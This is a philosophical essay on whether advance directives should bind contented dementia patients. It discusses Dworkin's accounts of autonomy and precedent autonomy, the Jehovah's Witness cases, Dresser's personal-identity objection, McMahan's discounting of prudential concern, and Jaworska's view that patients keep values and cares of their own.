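A supporter of the evidentiary view could answer that officials would often misjudge which choices people themselves regard as bad for them. A blanket right might then promote welfare even though some of the choices it protects do not. This answer is plausible for the smoker but less so for the patient who gives up her treatment, because her right to put someone else first doesn't seem to depend on how well people in general judge their own interests.

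Dworkin preferred the integrity view, in which autonomy makes each person responsible for shaping her life according to "some coherent and distinctive sense of character, conviction, and interest". The right to autonomy protects a general ability to do this, so it also covers individual choices that are weak or capricious. For example, a smoker keeps his right to smoke even if smoking conflicts with his own values.

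### What the two views imply for a patient with dementia

On the evidentiary view, a patient with serious dementia has no right to have her present choices respected. Someone who can no longer follow an argument is unlikely to know her interests better than her doctors. If she wants one thing today and the opposite the next time she is lucid, it may not even make sense to say she knows what is good for her.

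On the integrity view, the answer is the same for serious dementia but different for mild dementia. Dworkin thought a mildly affected patient keeps her right to autonomy if her choices are reasonably stable, fit the general character of her earlier life, and are no more inconsistent than other people's. He thought she loses it once her demands systematically contradict one another or reflect no coherent character, and "perhaps" also if her choices are "radically discontinuous" with her earlier values. This last condition needs some defense, because a competent person who converts to a new religion at fifty may also break with his earlier values, and nobody thinks he has lost the right to run his life. Without the condition, though, a patient whose new preferences are steady and consistent might still have the right.

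Dworkin also considered patients who are lucid only from time to time. Such a patient may seem to take charge of her life for a while, decline, and then become lucid again with contrary wishes. Dworkin denied that she has the capacity for autonomy "periodically", because that capacity is the ability to give structure to a continuing life. This is harsh for a woman who understands, on one clear afternoon, that she has pneumonia and asks for antibiotics. She may well have the capacity to make that decision, and doctors who assess capacity one decision at a time would then follow her request without consulting her directive. On Dworkin's view, respect for her autonomy would not require them to follow her request.

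The two views disagree more sharply about past choices. On the evidentiary view, a person who writes a directive is predicting what her interests will be in circumstances she has never encountered, after her preferences have changed. She is poorly placed to do this, so the case for following the directive against her present interests is very weak. On the integrity view, she is making a judgment about the kind of life she wants to have led, and the right to autonomy exists to protect such judgments. Dworkin therefore concluded that she has precedent autonomy, a right to have her past competent decisions respected after she loses capacity, even when they conflict with her present desires. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* (Graham, 2020) explains that on this account doctors follow the directive because it expressed her autonomy and she has made no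 later autonomous decision to replace it, not because it is good evidence of what is in her interests now.

### The Jehovah's Witness who asks for blood

Dworkin used several versions of a story about a Jehovah's Witness to answer an objection to this argument. The objection is that autonomy protects only present decisions, since a competent person can change his mind and nobody holds him to what he wanted last year.

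In the first version, the Witness worries that his resolve will fail. He signs a formal document telling doctors not to give him blood even if he asks for it, much as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not go to the Sirens. Later he needs a transfusion to survive and, while still competent, pleads for one. Dworkin expected his readers to agree that respect for autonomy does not require the doctors to ignore this plea, but he saw two possible explanations. One is that a past decision is only evidence of what someone wants now, and the plea is better evidence. If so, precedent autonomy is an illusion. The other is that a past decision has its own authority until the person cancels it, and the plea, as a new exercise of his autonomy, does cancel it.

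Dworkin counted the frightened Witness's plea as autonomous, though this is open to question because the plea clashes with the Witness's faith. According to *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, respect for autonomy does not require anyone to honor a desire that a person does not hold competently, and such desires may include those that clash with the person's deeply held values. But Dworkin thought that people who give in to temptation can still be exercising autonomy. He considered it a serious mistake to confuse a man who can live by his convictions but fails to with a man who has lost the ability.

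In the second version, the accident that makes the transfusion necessary also deranges the Witness, who then demands blood. If past decisions are only evidence of present wishes, the doctors can give him blood without violating his autonomy, since he plainly wants it, but they would violate it if only an autonomous change of mind can cancel a past decision.

To decide between the principles, Dworkin supposed that the Witness would become competent again and be appalled at having had a treatment he thinks much worse than dying. He believed that giving the Witness blood would, in that case, violate his autonomy. Because the Witness is asking for blood, the doctors could not justify withholding it by saying that he still objects, as they could if he were asleep. Dworkin concluded that they must be relying on the second principle, that the Witness's earlier decision stands until he changes his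 mind while competent.

Sparing the Witness regret cannot be the whole reason for refusing him blood when he is temporarily deranged. In Dworkin's third version, the Witness is competent when he pleads for blood, although everyone is confident that he will be appalled tomorrow. Dworkin thought the doctors should give it to him. The expected regret is the same in both cases, so the different answer must come from whether he is competent when he asks. Dworkin took the deranged man's later regret to matter only because it confirms that he had not changed his mind while competent.

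### Temporary derangement and permanent loss

Margo will not recover, and her case differs in this respect from the one on which Dworkin's argument most depends. The following table shows whether the doctors should give the Witness blood, on Dworkin's reasoning:

| State of the Witness when he asks | He will later be appalled | He will never regret it |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | Give it | Give it |
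| Not competent | Withhold it | Not considered, but closest to Margo's case |

The two answers in the middle column show that expected regret is not sufficient to justify withholding blood, but they leave open whether it is necessary. Perhaps doctors may withhold blood only if the patient is incompetent when he asks for it and will later regain competence and have to live with what they did. If so, the Witness cases do not support withholding antibiotics from Margo.

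We can try to fill the gap by changing the story again, so that the accident leaves the Witness permanently deranged. With a transfusion he will live for five more cheerful years and never recover his faith. Some people will still think that giving him blood wrongs him, and that is some evidence for Dworkin's principle. But their reaction may depend on what the Witness objected to. He thought that accepting blood was forbidden however well his life went afterwards. In her imagined directive, Margo objects to a kind of life, and the strength of that objection may depend on how that life turns out. The changed story therefore supports Dworkin less in her case than in the Witness's.

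Temporary derangement also leaves more of the earlier person in place. Dworkin allowed that a sleeping patient continues to object to a treatment, in the sense that he is disposed to object to it. Something similar seems true of the deranged Witness. His faith will return without a second conversion when his mind clears, so it has presumably survived the derangement. He can want blood now and still object to it, just as a reluctant smoker objects to the cigarettes he wants. A supporter of the first principle could therefore treat the signed document as evidence of a conviction the Witness still has. That conviction would explain why the doctors should withhold blood, even if past decisions have no authority of their own. This explanation doesn't extend to Margo if dementia has destroyed the convictions behind her directive.

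Dworkin can still defend his conclusion by appealing to the integrity view. People who care about the character of their whole lives naturally care how others will treat them if they develop dementia. Someone who refuses life-prolonging treatment in advance may think that living on with dementia would compromise the character of her life as a whole. If others enforce her decision only when she still agrees with it, she loses control over a part of her life that matters to her. This is a serious argument, and it does not depend on any hope of recovery.

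But the argument has to show more than that Margo's present wishes lack authority. Her directive might not bind her doctors even if she can no longer cancel it. Perhaps neither her past decision nor her present wishes have the authority of a competent choice, in which case her doctors should do what is best for her. Gillett (2018) argues in *Advance decisions in dementia* that Dworkin overstates how far the right extends, and that even the integrity view does not require honoring advance decisions.

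One could support Gillett's claim by stressing that the integrity view values leading one's own life. A woman who was free to make her own decisions until she developed dementia led her life for as long as she could, and what doctors do afterwards cannot change that. Dworkin would probably reply that people lead their lives partly by arranging for times when they will not be in control. A patient can forbid a surgeon to remove an organ, and a surgeon who removes it while she is unconscious violates her autonomy. That is a good reply, but the surgical patient will wake up and probably still object. It is hard to find an uncontroversial case in which a decision still binds others after a conscious patient has permanently lost the values behind it.

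### Only actual decisions count

Dworkin's right applies only if there is "evidence of an actual past decision contemplating the circumstances" the patient is now in. A surrogate cannot invoke it just because refusing treatment would fit the way the patient used to live. Dworkin thought that the integrity view, which lets a person construct her own life, does not permit others to construct for her whatever life they find most consistent.

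Dworkin illustrated this with *In re Spring*, a case that a Massachusetts court decided in 1980. The patient's family persuaded a judge to end his care by arguing that he had been energetic and had loved physical pursuits he could no longer manage. They took this to suggest that he would not wish to go on living if he were competent. Dworkin thought such speculation may help to show what is in a patient's best interests, but it cannot establish a decision that the patient never made.

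Dworkin's view conflicts with the usual ranking of standards for surrogates, which puts substituted judgment above best interests out of respect for the patient's autonomy. He thought a reconstruction of what the patient would have chosen was only evidence about her interests, and he suggested that it may be misleading to treat the two standards as separate tests. If he was right, a surrogate without a directive cannot appeal to autonomy as a reason to let a contented patient die. The surrogate would need to show that death is better for her, and would then face all the difficulties of Dworkin's argument about her good.

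Graham's example of Frieda shows how much the requirement excludes. Frieda is 32 and has a severe brain injury from a cycling accident. Two months later, she shows no awareness in bedside examinations. Based on feelings she expressed about her grandmother's long disability, her husband believes she would not want to go on living with severe disability. Under the usual approach, he could base a substituted judgment on what she said. By Dworkin's standard, her remarks are probably not a decision about her own treatment.

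Many written directives may also fail the test. Graham reports that only about 25 to 30 percent of people have one. Most directives are broad statements, such as a refusal of life-sustaining treatment, and they are often uninformed or inconsistent. Graham argues that holding people to uninformed decisions does not respect their autonomy. Someone who refused treatment because they pictured dementia as constant fear and confusion has arguably not decided whether to be treated for pneumonia while contented. Rupina, Hawkins's fictional patient, meets the requirement because she knew that some patients are happy and refused treatment anyway. Dworkin acknowledged that the right plays no part in decisions about the great majority of people with dementia, since they never actually made such a decision.

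### When the patient pleads to live

Dworkin accepted that doctors might sometimes be right not to carry out even a competent past decision. He called the consequences of his argument "austere" and expected many people to be outraged at the thought of letting a patient die because of a document she signed years earlier, when she now very much wants to live. He insisted that her right to autonomy "unambiguously requires" refusing her plea. But he allowed that we may be unable to refuse it, may think it inhumane to refuse anyone's plea for life, or may have other good reasons to treat her. In his view, doctors who treated her for any of these reasons would violate her autonomy, even if they were right to treat her.

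This makes his position more moderate but less definite. Rupina has told her caregivers that she is afraid of dying, so the reluctance to refuse a plea for life protects her. Margo may not understand that she is ill, so she may never ask for treatment. It would be strange if that gave her weaker protection, since she stands to lose as much as Rupina does.

Her welfare could be one of the "other good reasons" for treating her. But a competent Jehovah's Witness also has much to gain from a transfusion, and doctors must still accept his refusal. If welfare can outweigh Margo's directive but not his refusal, her directive must have less authority than his present decision. Dresser had already reached that conclusion about directives in general. Dworkin leaves room for it but does not explain how much weight a past decision has when it conflicts with other moral reasons.

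### Shiffrin's objection

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin rejects Dworkin's account of what autonomy protects. In a chapter of a 2004 collection on Dworkin's work, she argued that it is important for people to be able to exercise their own will and so control what they experience. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's interpretation, a patient who can still choose and have preferences has this ability, even if she has no settled values. Her present choices therefore deserve protection, and her present interests can override her past ones.

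Everyday care gives this objection some force. Suppose that while Margo is painting, a nurse takes her hand and guides the brush to make a better picture, and Margo doesn't mind. Margo may enjoy herself as much as before, but it still seems that the nurse should have let her paint her own circles. Dworkin holds that a patient with serious dementia has no right to have any of her choices respected for reasons of autonomy, so he would have to explain in some other way what the nurse did wrong. Shiffrin can say that the nurse put her own will in place of Margo's.

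The implications of Shiffrin's view for medical treatment are less clear. A patient like Rupina, who asks to live, is exercising her will. If Margo does not realize that she has pneumonia, she is making no choice about antibiotics, although they would let her go on making other choices. If a confused patient fights off a nurse who is trying to inject antibiotics, her will seems to count against treatment, just as a small child's protest counts against a vaccination. Adults override the child for her own good, and most would probably override the patient for the same reason. An exercise of will can therefore deserve protection without being decisive. This matters less in Rupina's case, because her will and, if Hawkins is right, her welfare both favor treatment.

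Gillett makes a related argument that autonomy may be valuable in different ways for different groups of patients. People with dementia may lack the abilities that the integrity view requires but still have some right to make present choices. In the journal article *Advance decisions in dementia*, Gillett bases this right on the "sense of liberty" that autonomy provides. If only the feeling of freedom matters, Dworkin could easily accommodate it as an experiential interest. He could also point out that caregivers might produce this feeling by deception, for instance by disguising a locked door so that the patient never tries to leave. To establish a right to autonomy, rather than another reason to keep her happy, Gillett probably needs something closer to Shiffrin's view, on which it matters that the patient actually controls some of what happens to her.

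A defender of Dworkin can accept that exercising one's will has value but say that acting on one's values is far more important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry offers this reply on behalf of those who give the earlier self priority. The reply is plausible as a comparison of two abilities, because most people would consider losing the ability to live by any convictions much worse than losing the ability to choose their own lunch.

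Yet the reply does not settle the conflict over treatment, because the patient used the more important ability years ago and is using the lesser one now. We can agree that the ability to act on values matters more and still doubt that every past use of it outweighs every present choice, especially the choice to go on living. The reply also depends on the patient no longer having values of her own, which Jaworska disputes for many patients in the middle stage of the disease.

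Dworkin answered Shiffrin in the same collection. In *Dworkin and His Critics*, a review of the collection, Dye says that Dworkin's argument assumes that the competent person and the person with dementia are "the same, single object of ethical inquiry". Dye thinks Shiffrin claims to accept this but wavers. On that assumption, Shiffrin cannot treat the directive as one person's attempt to control another. But the assumption does not show which of the patient's decisions should prevail, because the directive and her present choices belong to the same person. When a competent person changes his mind, we take both decisions to be his and follow the later one. Dworkin therefore still needs to claim that a patient with serious dementia can no longer cancel her earlier decision, and that the decision keeps its authority when she cannot.

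## Whether the earlier and present patient share one set of interests

Dworkin assumes in both arguments that the woman who signed the directive and the woman with pneumonia are the same person. If they are two people, following the directive does not respect the patient's autonomy, and a fitting end to the signer's life does not benefit the patient. *Descendants and Advance Directives* credits Dresser with first formulating this objection. Allen Buchanan later called it "the slavery argument", and David DeGrazia called it "the someone-else problem".

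### If Margo were someone new

Dresser's 1986 article starts with the milder claim that a patient's interests may change after she signs an advance directive, even though she remains the same person. Once she has lost capacity, she cannot revise her instructions to reflect that change.

Dresser then offered a more radical version, based on the work of the British philosopher Derek Parfit. On a psychological-continuity account of identity, someone remains the same person over time because her earlier and later mental states are linked. Some links are direct, as when she remembers a holiday or carries out a plan she made last year. Parfit called these direct links connectedness, and overlapping chains of them continuity. For example, a woman of eighty may remember nothing of being six, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being six. Connectedness and continuity both come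 in degrees. Dresser argued that if little or nothing links Margo to the signer, the signer has no more right than anyone else to decide Margo's fate.

The difference between chains and direct links matters because dementia usually develops gradually. Margo on any given day is much like Margo the day before, so the chain back to the signer may never break, however little Margo now has in common with her. Dresser's argument is stronger if identity depends on direct links. But direct links fade in healthy lives too, and few people think a woman is literally a different person at eighty than she was at six.

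Boniolo (2021), in *Demented patients and the quandaries of identity*, objects that Dresser never identifies the moment when one person replaces another. This does not defeat Dresser's view, since nobody can name the day a child becomes an adult either. Boniolo's stronger objection is that people with severe dementia sometimes have lucid episodes. If dementia had replaced the signer with someone else, the signer would seem to return during each episode and then disappear again.

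The two-person view also has implications well beyond the directive's authority. It implies that Margo has no claim to the signer's savings and that the signer's husband never married Margo. Most people who want to give Margo antibiotics would reject these conclusions.

Even if the signer no longer exists, her wishes may still count. Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit vast estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard a husband without those ideals as someone else. Parfit thought that when the older man does ask, she could plausibly believe that he cannot release her from her promise, because the man she made it to is gone. On this view, a change of identity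 makes the earlier wish harder to cancel. Dresser asked in a footnote why a promise to someone who no longer exists should bind the wife when her living husband has a strong interest at stake. Her objection is even stronger in Margo's case, because the patient stands to lose her life rather than land.

### A right over one's successor

Buchanan and Dan Brock replied that a person continues to exist until very little psychological continuity remains. Buchanan called this a "compromise position" in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem*. On their view, dementia severe enough to end that continuity also destroys some of the preconditions for being a person, in the philosophical sense of a being with abilities such as reasoning and self-awareness. There is therefore no new person whose claims could compete with the signer's.

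This does not explain why the signer should control what happens after she has ceased to exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Buchanan and Brock thought she has "something like a property right" over a successor who is not a person, much as people have a say over what happens to their corpses. The entry notes that extending such a right to conscious beings needs further defense. A corpse loses nothing when others carry out the dead person's instructions, but Margo would lose several happy years. A dog may be a closer comparison. Owners have wide control over their dogs, but most people would think it wrong to let a happy dog die of an infection that cheap antibiotics could cure.

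Buchanan and Brock also argued that interests can outlive the ability to care about them. Davis, in *Surviving Interests and Living Wills*, quotes their reasoning that if interests can survive death, they can certainly survive lesser losses, including the loss of personal identity. Davis thinks this assumes too much about death and argues instead from the difference between ceasing to care about something and losing the capacity to care. One of Davis's examples is a woman of 65 who told her surgeon that life was worth living only if she could be "healthy and independent", and then had a disabling stroke. She never became indifferent to her independence, but the stroke took away her ability to care about it.

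Davis imagines a case to show that an interest can survive such a loss. A Jehovah's Witness has a disease that leaves her permanently asleep, though her brain is undamaged. Her doctor knows that she refused blood transfusions but gives her one anyway. A year later someone discovers a cure, and she wakes up outraged. Davis thinks the doctor wronged her at the time of the transfusion, when no one expected her to wake, and that the best explanation is that her interest in avoiding blood had survived. It survived only because the laws of nature allowed her to recover. They also allow a cure for Alzheimer's disease, so Davis concludes that the interests behind a directive can survive dementia.

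The sleeping Witness's brain is intact, whereas doctors would have to rebuild Margo's, and the result might be a new person with similar convictions. Davis answers with a version of Parfit's theory on which restored memories and convictions preserve identity if a reliable process restores them. The survival of Margo's interests then depends on a disputed theory of identity. Unlike Margo, the Witness also has no waking life that her old interest could conflict with. Her case is reasonable evidence that an interest can survive, but not of how much weight Margo's old interest should have against her present ones.

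### Delirium and ownership of the body

Rutenkröger (2025), in *Navigating Dementia and Delirium*, accepts for the sake of argument that dementia creates a new person and still defends the advance directive. Margo 1 signs the directive, and Margo 2 is the happy dementia patient who catches pneumonia. The pneumonia causes delirium, a sudden disturbance of attention and awareness that can cause delusions. If dementia can create a new person, so can delirium, and the result is Margo 3, who has few pleasures and much distress. Treating Margo 3 for the sake of Margo 2's pleasures makes no sense, because Margo 2 is gone either way. Rutenkröger argues that Margo 1 has a right of self-ownership over the body because she lived in it first, and concludes that her instructions should prevail when nobody can predict how the patient will fare.

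Persad (2019), in *Advance directives, personal identity, and the body*, also asks what follows if dementia produces a different individual. Rutenkröger reports that Persad defends directives by appealing to rights over one's body after death. By analogy with posthumous pregnancy, Persad argues that the earlier individual may refuse to let her body support the later one, even if the later one then dies. But a fetus is a separate organism that depends on the woman's body, while Margo 2 has no other body of her own. If she really is a new person, it is hard to see why having lived in the body first should give Margo 1 the right to end Margo 2's life. Buchanan and Brock themselves allowed others to override the right "to secure some very important good or avoid some important harm", and several contented years could be such a good.

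The medical part of Rutenkröger's argument is more persuasive. In one study Rutenkröger cites, about a third of older patients hospitalized with pneumonia had at least one symptom of delirium, and such symptoms predicted death within a year. Another study linked delirium in people with dementia to faster mental decline for up to five years. These findings are reasons to hesitate before treating Margo, but they apply just as well if she is the same person she was before her dementia.

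Suppose, for simplicity, that treatment leads to a miserable outcome one time in three and a good one otherwise. Treatment is then a bad bet for Margo only if the miserable outcome is more than twice as bad for her as the good outcome is good. The odds may be worse for someone with advanced dementia. But delirium sometimes clears within hours or days, and her doctors could give antibiotics now and switch to comfort care if the delirium persists.

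Rutenkröger admits that the argument does not seem to apply if the pneumonia is easy to treat and the patient does not become delirious, but replies that many nursing-home residents with dementia have a lot of pain and other symptoms, so their overall well-being may be poor even when an acute illness is curable. That is a good reason to examine how a particular patient is doing, but we already know that Margo is doing well.

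### Does a changed mind mean a new individual?

DeGrazia rejects one argument that severe dementia results in a new individual. A patient may lose the abilities that make someone a person, but this means she has ceased to exist only if people are essentially persons, meaning that none of us could exist without being one. Being a person might instead be like being a teenager, which people stop being at twenty without ceasing to exist.

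Olson and Witt argue in *Against Person Essentialism* that the assumption DeGrazia rejects, that every person is essentially a person, has implausible consequences. It implies that nothing can gain or lose the mental abilities that make it a person. A fetus could then never become a person, and no person could develop dementia so severe that she stopped being one. They also argue that the assumption rules out all the familiar psychological-continuity accounts of identity.

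One alternative is that we are human animals. On this view, which Limbaugh (2016) describes in discussing a similar directive, a person exists as long as the animal does, so Margo is plainly the person who signed the directive. But DeGrazia's point alone does not establish this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that we might instead be conscious minds of some simpler kind, and a drastic enough change could still replace one mind with another.

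Many people say that a relative with dementia is "not the same person" without meaning that the relative has ceased to exist. Vulliermet and Kenis (2024), in *That was just your life*, distinguish two ideas that this phrase conflates: numerical identity, which is being one and the same individual, and narrative identity, which is a person's conception of who she is. They argue that dementia changes a person's narrative identity but not her numerical identity. Auguste Deter, the first patient with Alzheimer's disease, used to say, "I have lost myself", which makes sense only if she still existed to have lost something.

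Vulliermet and Kenis also describe Mrs. G., who was mute and did not interact with her husband until an anti-dementia drug greatly improved her condition. They take her case to suggest that a self that seems to have gone may only be dormant. This single case is some evidence against declaring a person gone because she no longer responds, but it doesn't show that Margo's old convictions are dormant.

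Boniolo defends numerical identity by comparing the brain with other organs. Nobody thinks that severe heart disease turns a patient into someone else, so Boniolo sees no reason to treat damage to the nervous system differently. This comparison overlooks a difference between brains and hearts. If surgeons could swap two people's brains, many of us would expect each person to go where her brain went, but we wouldn't expect the same with hearts. That intuition doesn't help Dresser, though, because Margo still has the brain she had when she signed, so it is reasonable to treat her as the signer.

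### One person with weaker concern for herself

Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), proposed a way to keep Dresser's insight without positing a second person. Ott (2009), in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, reproduces McMahan's main example in full. In it, a woman who has devoted her life to creative intellectual work is in the very early stages of Alzheimer's disease. She believes that living on with dementia would be "horribly degrading, worse than simply ceasing to exist", but accepts that her life will be worth living as long as she remains competent.

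Prudential concern is the special concern a person has for her own past and future. We usually assume that it depends on identity, so that a person has it for the whole of her own life and for nobody else's. McMahan argued that it should also weaken as psychological connection weakens. On his view, the woman in his example will still exist when she has severe dementia, but she has less reason for prudential concern about that period than about next week.

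Invented numbers can illustrate this. In the earlier example, five contented years with dementia were worth 3 points each, or 15 in total. Suppose the connection between the earlier and the present self is 0.2, where 1 is full connection. From the earlier self's standpoint, the benefit of 15 then counts as only 3. She therefore has reason to prefer an early death if the unwanted ending would harm her by more than 3 points, rather than more than 15, which makes her directive look more sensible.

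But the same discount applies in the other direction. If avoiding that ending is an interest of the earlier self, the present self has reason to give it only a fifth of its weight, so it would have to be worth more than 75 points to outweigh her own 15 points.

| Connection between the two selves | Earlier self favors an early death if the ending costs more than | Present self has reason to accept one if the ending costs more than |
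|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 75 |

The two selves agree about every case when they are fully connected, but they disagree about more cases as the connection weakens. The discount does not tell a surrogate which self to follow when they disagree.

Supporters of the directive could also argue that Margo has only a weak connection to her own future, because next year she will remember little of this one. If that connection is also 0.2, the coming years are worth only 3 points to her now. The earlier self's 30-point interest, discounted to 6, would then outweigh them even from Margo's standpoint. This would fit McMahan's controversial claim that a patient with severe dementia does not have a strong interest in continuing to live. But psychological connection includes tastes, habits and attachments as well as memory. The real Margo painted the same circles every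 day, so she may have been quite closely connected to herself a year later.

DeGrazia suggested that the earlier self can increase her rational concern for the later one by seeing the years with dementia as part of her own life story. In the encyclopedia entry, Jaworska objects that reason requires prudential concern, and a person can't adjust it by choosing how to tell her story. Someone who deludedly wrote a stranger into her autobiography would not gain a prudential reason to look after him. DeGrazia's suggestion would also be awkward for many signers, who write directives because they don't see life with dementia as part of their story.

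### The higher self and the interest in survival

McMahan sided with the earlier self for reasons that do not depend on the discount. He called her the "higher self" because she is rational and autonomous. He argued that her interests belong to the longer and more substantial part of the life, whose stages are strongly connected. He also thought the interests of a patient who is no longer a person are slight by comparison.

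Ott argues that McMahan's theory supports the opposite conclusion. If the weak connection between the two selves gives them less reason to care about each other, it should also weaken the earlier self's authority over the later one. This is a serious problem for a defense of directives based on the patient's concern for herself. McMahan could answer that the earlier self's interests simply outweigh the later self's. But then he is treating the two selves much like separate parties, and Hawkins has questioned whether past stages of a life have claims of this kind. We also don't usually let the more rational or longer-lived of two separate parties decide whether the other gets antibiotics.

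Jaworska agrees that the connection may be weak but resolves the conflict differently. If the present patient is still a person, her rights as a person mean that her own interests should control her treatment. Even in the harder case, where the patient is no longer a person, Jaworska thinks we should ask how vital each interest is and not simply favor the interests of the higher self.

Jaworska starts with an earlier self who had only a weak preference to die, because she didn't want to complicate her relationships with relatives she cared little about. It would be hard to justify letting a contented patient die for the sake of that preference, even if she is no longer a person. Jaworska then makes the more controversial claim that a highly vital interest of the present patient can outweigh even a serious interest of the earlier self. She therefore ranks survival above the wish to protect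 the shape of a life, which a final period of dementia can damage only to a limited extent.

Jaworska's first case refutes any rule that the earlier self always takes priority. Her second claim depends on how much survival matters to a being who may have little idea of her own future. McMahan could point out that a fish loses everything when it dies, yet few people think its interest in survival is very strong. Jaworska has to answer that the years ahead are worth much more to the patient than a fish's are to the fish. That is plausible for a patient who enjoys gardening, music and company, but less plausible for one near the end of the disease who is barely aware of her surroundings. McMahan's conclusion is easier to accept in that later stage.

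Most of the dispute remains even if everyone grants that Margo is the signer. Dresser's milder argument about changed interests does not depend on their being different people, and Buccafurni (2004), in *Advance Directives and the Problem of Personal Identity*, makes one objection to directives that applies even if identity survives dementia. Hawkins grants identity and still thinks that treatment is best for the patient. Identity does let Dworkin answer the charge that the directive lets one person sacrifice another, since people may sacrifice some of their own future good for the sake of their lives as a whole but may not impose that sacrifice on a stranger. This makes the signer's claim over Margo legitimate in principle, but it does not show that the claim is strong enough to justify letting her die. The claim is much weaker if Margo has values of her own, because it then has to outweigh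 her present view of what matters as well as her pleasures.

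## Whether the contented patient still has values of her own

Both of Dworkin's arguments for following Margo's directive depend on his claim that she has no current opinion about what makes her life good. Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts most of his reasoning but rejects one premise in each argument. She disputes the premise in his argument about the patient's good that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests, and the premise in his argument about autonomy that they have lost the capacity for it.

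### Holding a value and acting on it

Dworkin defined the capacity for autonomy as the ability to act from "genuine preference or character or conviction or a sense of self". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Jaworska points out that this definition combines the ability to have convictions with the ability to put them into practice. Putting them into practice takes memory, planning and a grasp of one's circumstances. Alzheimer's disease can destroy this second ability and spare the first. A woman in the middle stage may still believe that she ought to help people, but forget within minutes whom she set out to help.

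Jaworska also distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it. As Franklin-Hall explains, a person who values something thinks it would be a mistake to stop valuing it. She can usually give a reason why it is good, and she accepts in principle that a better reason could change her mind. She tends to feel proud when she lives up to the value and ashamed when she doesn't. Carter adds that the value's importance does not depend on her own experiences. A smoker would often be glad to lose his craving for cigarettes, but he would be horrified by a pill that stopped him caring about his daughter, and a comforting lie about how she is doing would not give him what he wants.

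None of these marks requires an opinion about one's life as a whole. Suppose a woman in a nursing home insists on giving half her cake to a new resident because he looks lonely. She judges that this is worth doing now, and she can do so without remembering that she was generous at forty. Healthy people make most of their decent choices this way. Franklin-Hall agrees with Jaworska that such local values can shape a person's interests, and adds that they sometimes deserve more weight than broader ones. Someone may have thought far less about his idea of the good life than about how he treats his neighbors.

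Some of Jaworska's evidence comes from the psychologist Steven Sabat, who recorded conversations with people who had Alzheimer's disease. After about five years with the disease, one woman could not name the day, month or year and had trouble finding her way around her day-care center. Yet she volunteered for research, and explained that she could have refused but would take part if it helped her and other people. Her reason went beyond her own feelings. Cantor, Choi and Young mention in *Dilemmas in Implementing Advance Directives of Patients with Advanced Dementia* (2025) that Jaworska also describes patients who could not recall their past but found kitchen tasks meaningful.

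Sabat's volunteer did what she had said she would do, which makes it less likely that she was only repeating a polite phrase she had used all her life. A handful of patients cannot show how common such cases are, though the editorial *Dementia, Decision Making, and Quality of Life* (2017) cites evidence that many people with dementia, even at more advanced stages, can still state their values and choices reliably. The volunteer's case is enough to show that a patient's confusion does not mean she has no values. Margo's daily painting might be something she values or only a pleasant habit. It would help to know whether she minded when a picture went wrong, or felt she had left something undone on a day without paints.

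### Helping a patient act on her values

If Jaworska is right, the conflict over treatment is often between two sets of critical interests. Jaworska's example in the encyclopedia entry is a patient who once valued independence above everything and refused to have her life prolonged with Alzheimer's disease. She has since lost that commitment but still values her ties to her family, which gives her a strong interest in living. Dworkin would set this interest aside because she is too confused to run her life by it. Jaworska thinks it should guide her care and that her surrogate's job includes supplying the planning and memory she lacks.

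This resembles supported decision-making, in which someone helps a person with a cognitive impairment make and carry out her own decisions. UC Riverside's *Supported Decision-Making for People with Dementia Should Focus on Their Values*, a plain-language summary of an article Jaworska co-wrote, compares values to a foundation and preferences to decorations. A supporter should therefore help the patient pursue what she values, even when this means resisting something she wants.

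An example that goes back to Jaworska's 1999 article involves a patient who badly wants a new truck. She also values her grandchildren's financial security, but does not see that the purchase would threaten it. Suppose she has $70,000, still talks about helping her grandchildren through college, and has found a truck for $60,000. Her supporter could start by putting the price next to a photograph of the grandchildren and talking through what the money is for. She may drop the idea, or be just as happy with a weekly drive in her son's truck. If she keeps asking and cannot hold the price and what the money is for in mind long enough to compare them, the supporter can refuse on the basis of the patient's own values.

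Now suppose she has $700,000. Buying the truck would no longer threaten her grandchildren's interests, so the supporter no longer has that reason to refuse, even if he thinks a truck is a foolish purchase for someone who cannot drive. A surrogate who judged by what a reasonable person would want might refuse in both cases.

The same method applies to medical treatment. If a patient pushes away a needle but looks forward to her daughter's visits, her surrogate can insist on antibiotics so that she can keep having those visits. The method can also support withholding treatment. Another patient might be content and still firmly believe that her care should not use up her family's savings. If she refused treatment in her directive partly for that reason, the value she still holds supports following it.

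Jaworska notes that the values a patient keeps are usually a reduced version of her original set. The woman who prized independence presumably loved her family too when she signed, but she considered both and decided that independence mattered more. Dementia then took away her concern for independence. Her present interest in living may come from the values that remain, rather than from a new judgment that family matters more. A supporter of Dworkin can therefore grant that she still has critical interests and argue that she ranked them herself while she could still compare them.

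Jaworska would treat the contented patient like anyone else whose values change over time. This is convincing for daily care, since nobody would turn away her grandchildren because she used to put work first. It is less convincing as a reason to set aside her advance directive, because people who change their values usually have a reason, and she has only forgotten her old ones. The comparison works only if losing a value to disease is enough like giving it up.

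### From valuing to caring

Jaworska later lowered the threshold from valuing to caring. As Franklin-Hall describes this view, a person cares about something when she has intense, lasting and connected emotions about it and treats it as important. She need not judge it good, or feel pride or shame about it. For example, a patient might look for the day center's cat every morning, save it scraps from her lunch, be sad while it is at the vet and brighten when it returns. She may be unable to say why the cat matters, but her feelings center on it for weeks, while a wish for coffee passes within an hour. Jaworska thinks such attachments hold a self together over time, so a patient who has them still has an outlook of her own.

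This later view complicates the truck example. Jaworska (2008), in *Caring, Minimal Autonomy, and the Limits of Liberalism*, discusses Lazaroff, a patient described by the surgeon Atul Gawande. Lazaroff had untreatable cancer and at most a few months to live, and chose a dangerous spinal operation that could not cure him. Gawande thought this was a bad choice, and it contradicted Lazaroff's professed values. Jaworska argues that a choice against one's own values can still be autonomous if it comes from something one cares about. If the patient in the truck example used to drive a truck with her late husband and asks about it every day, her wish for one may come from a deep attachment. Her supporter would then need a stronger reason to refuse.

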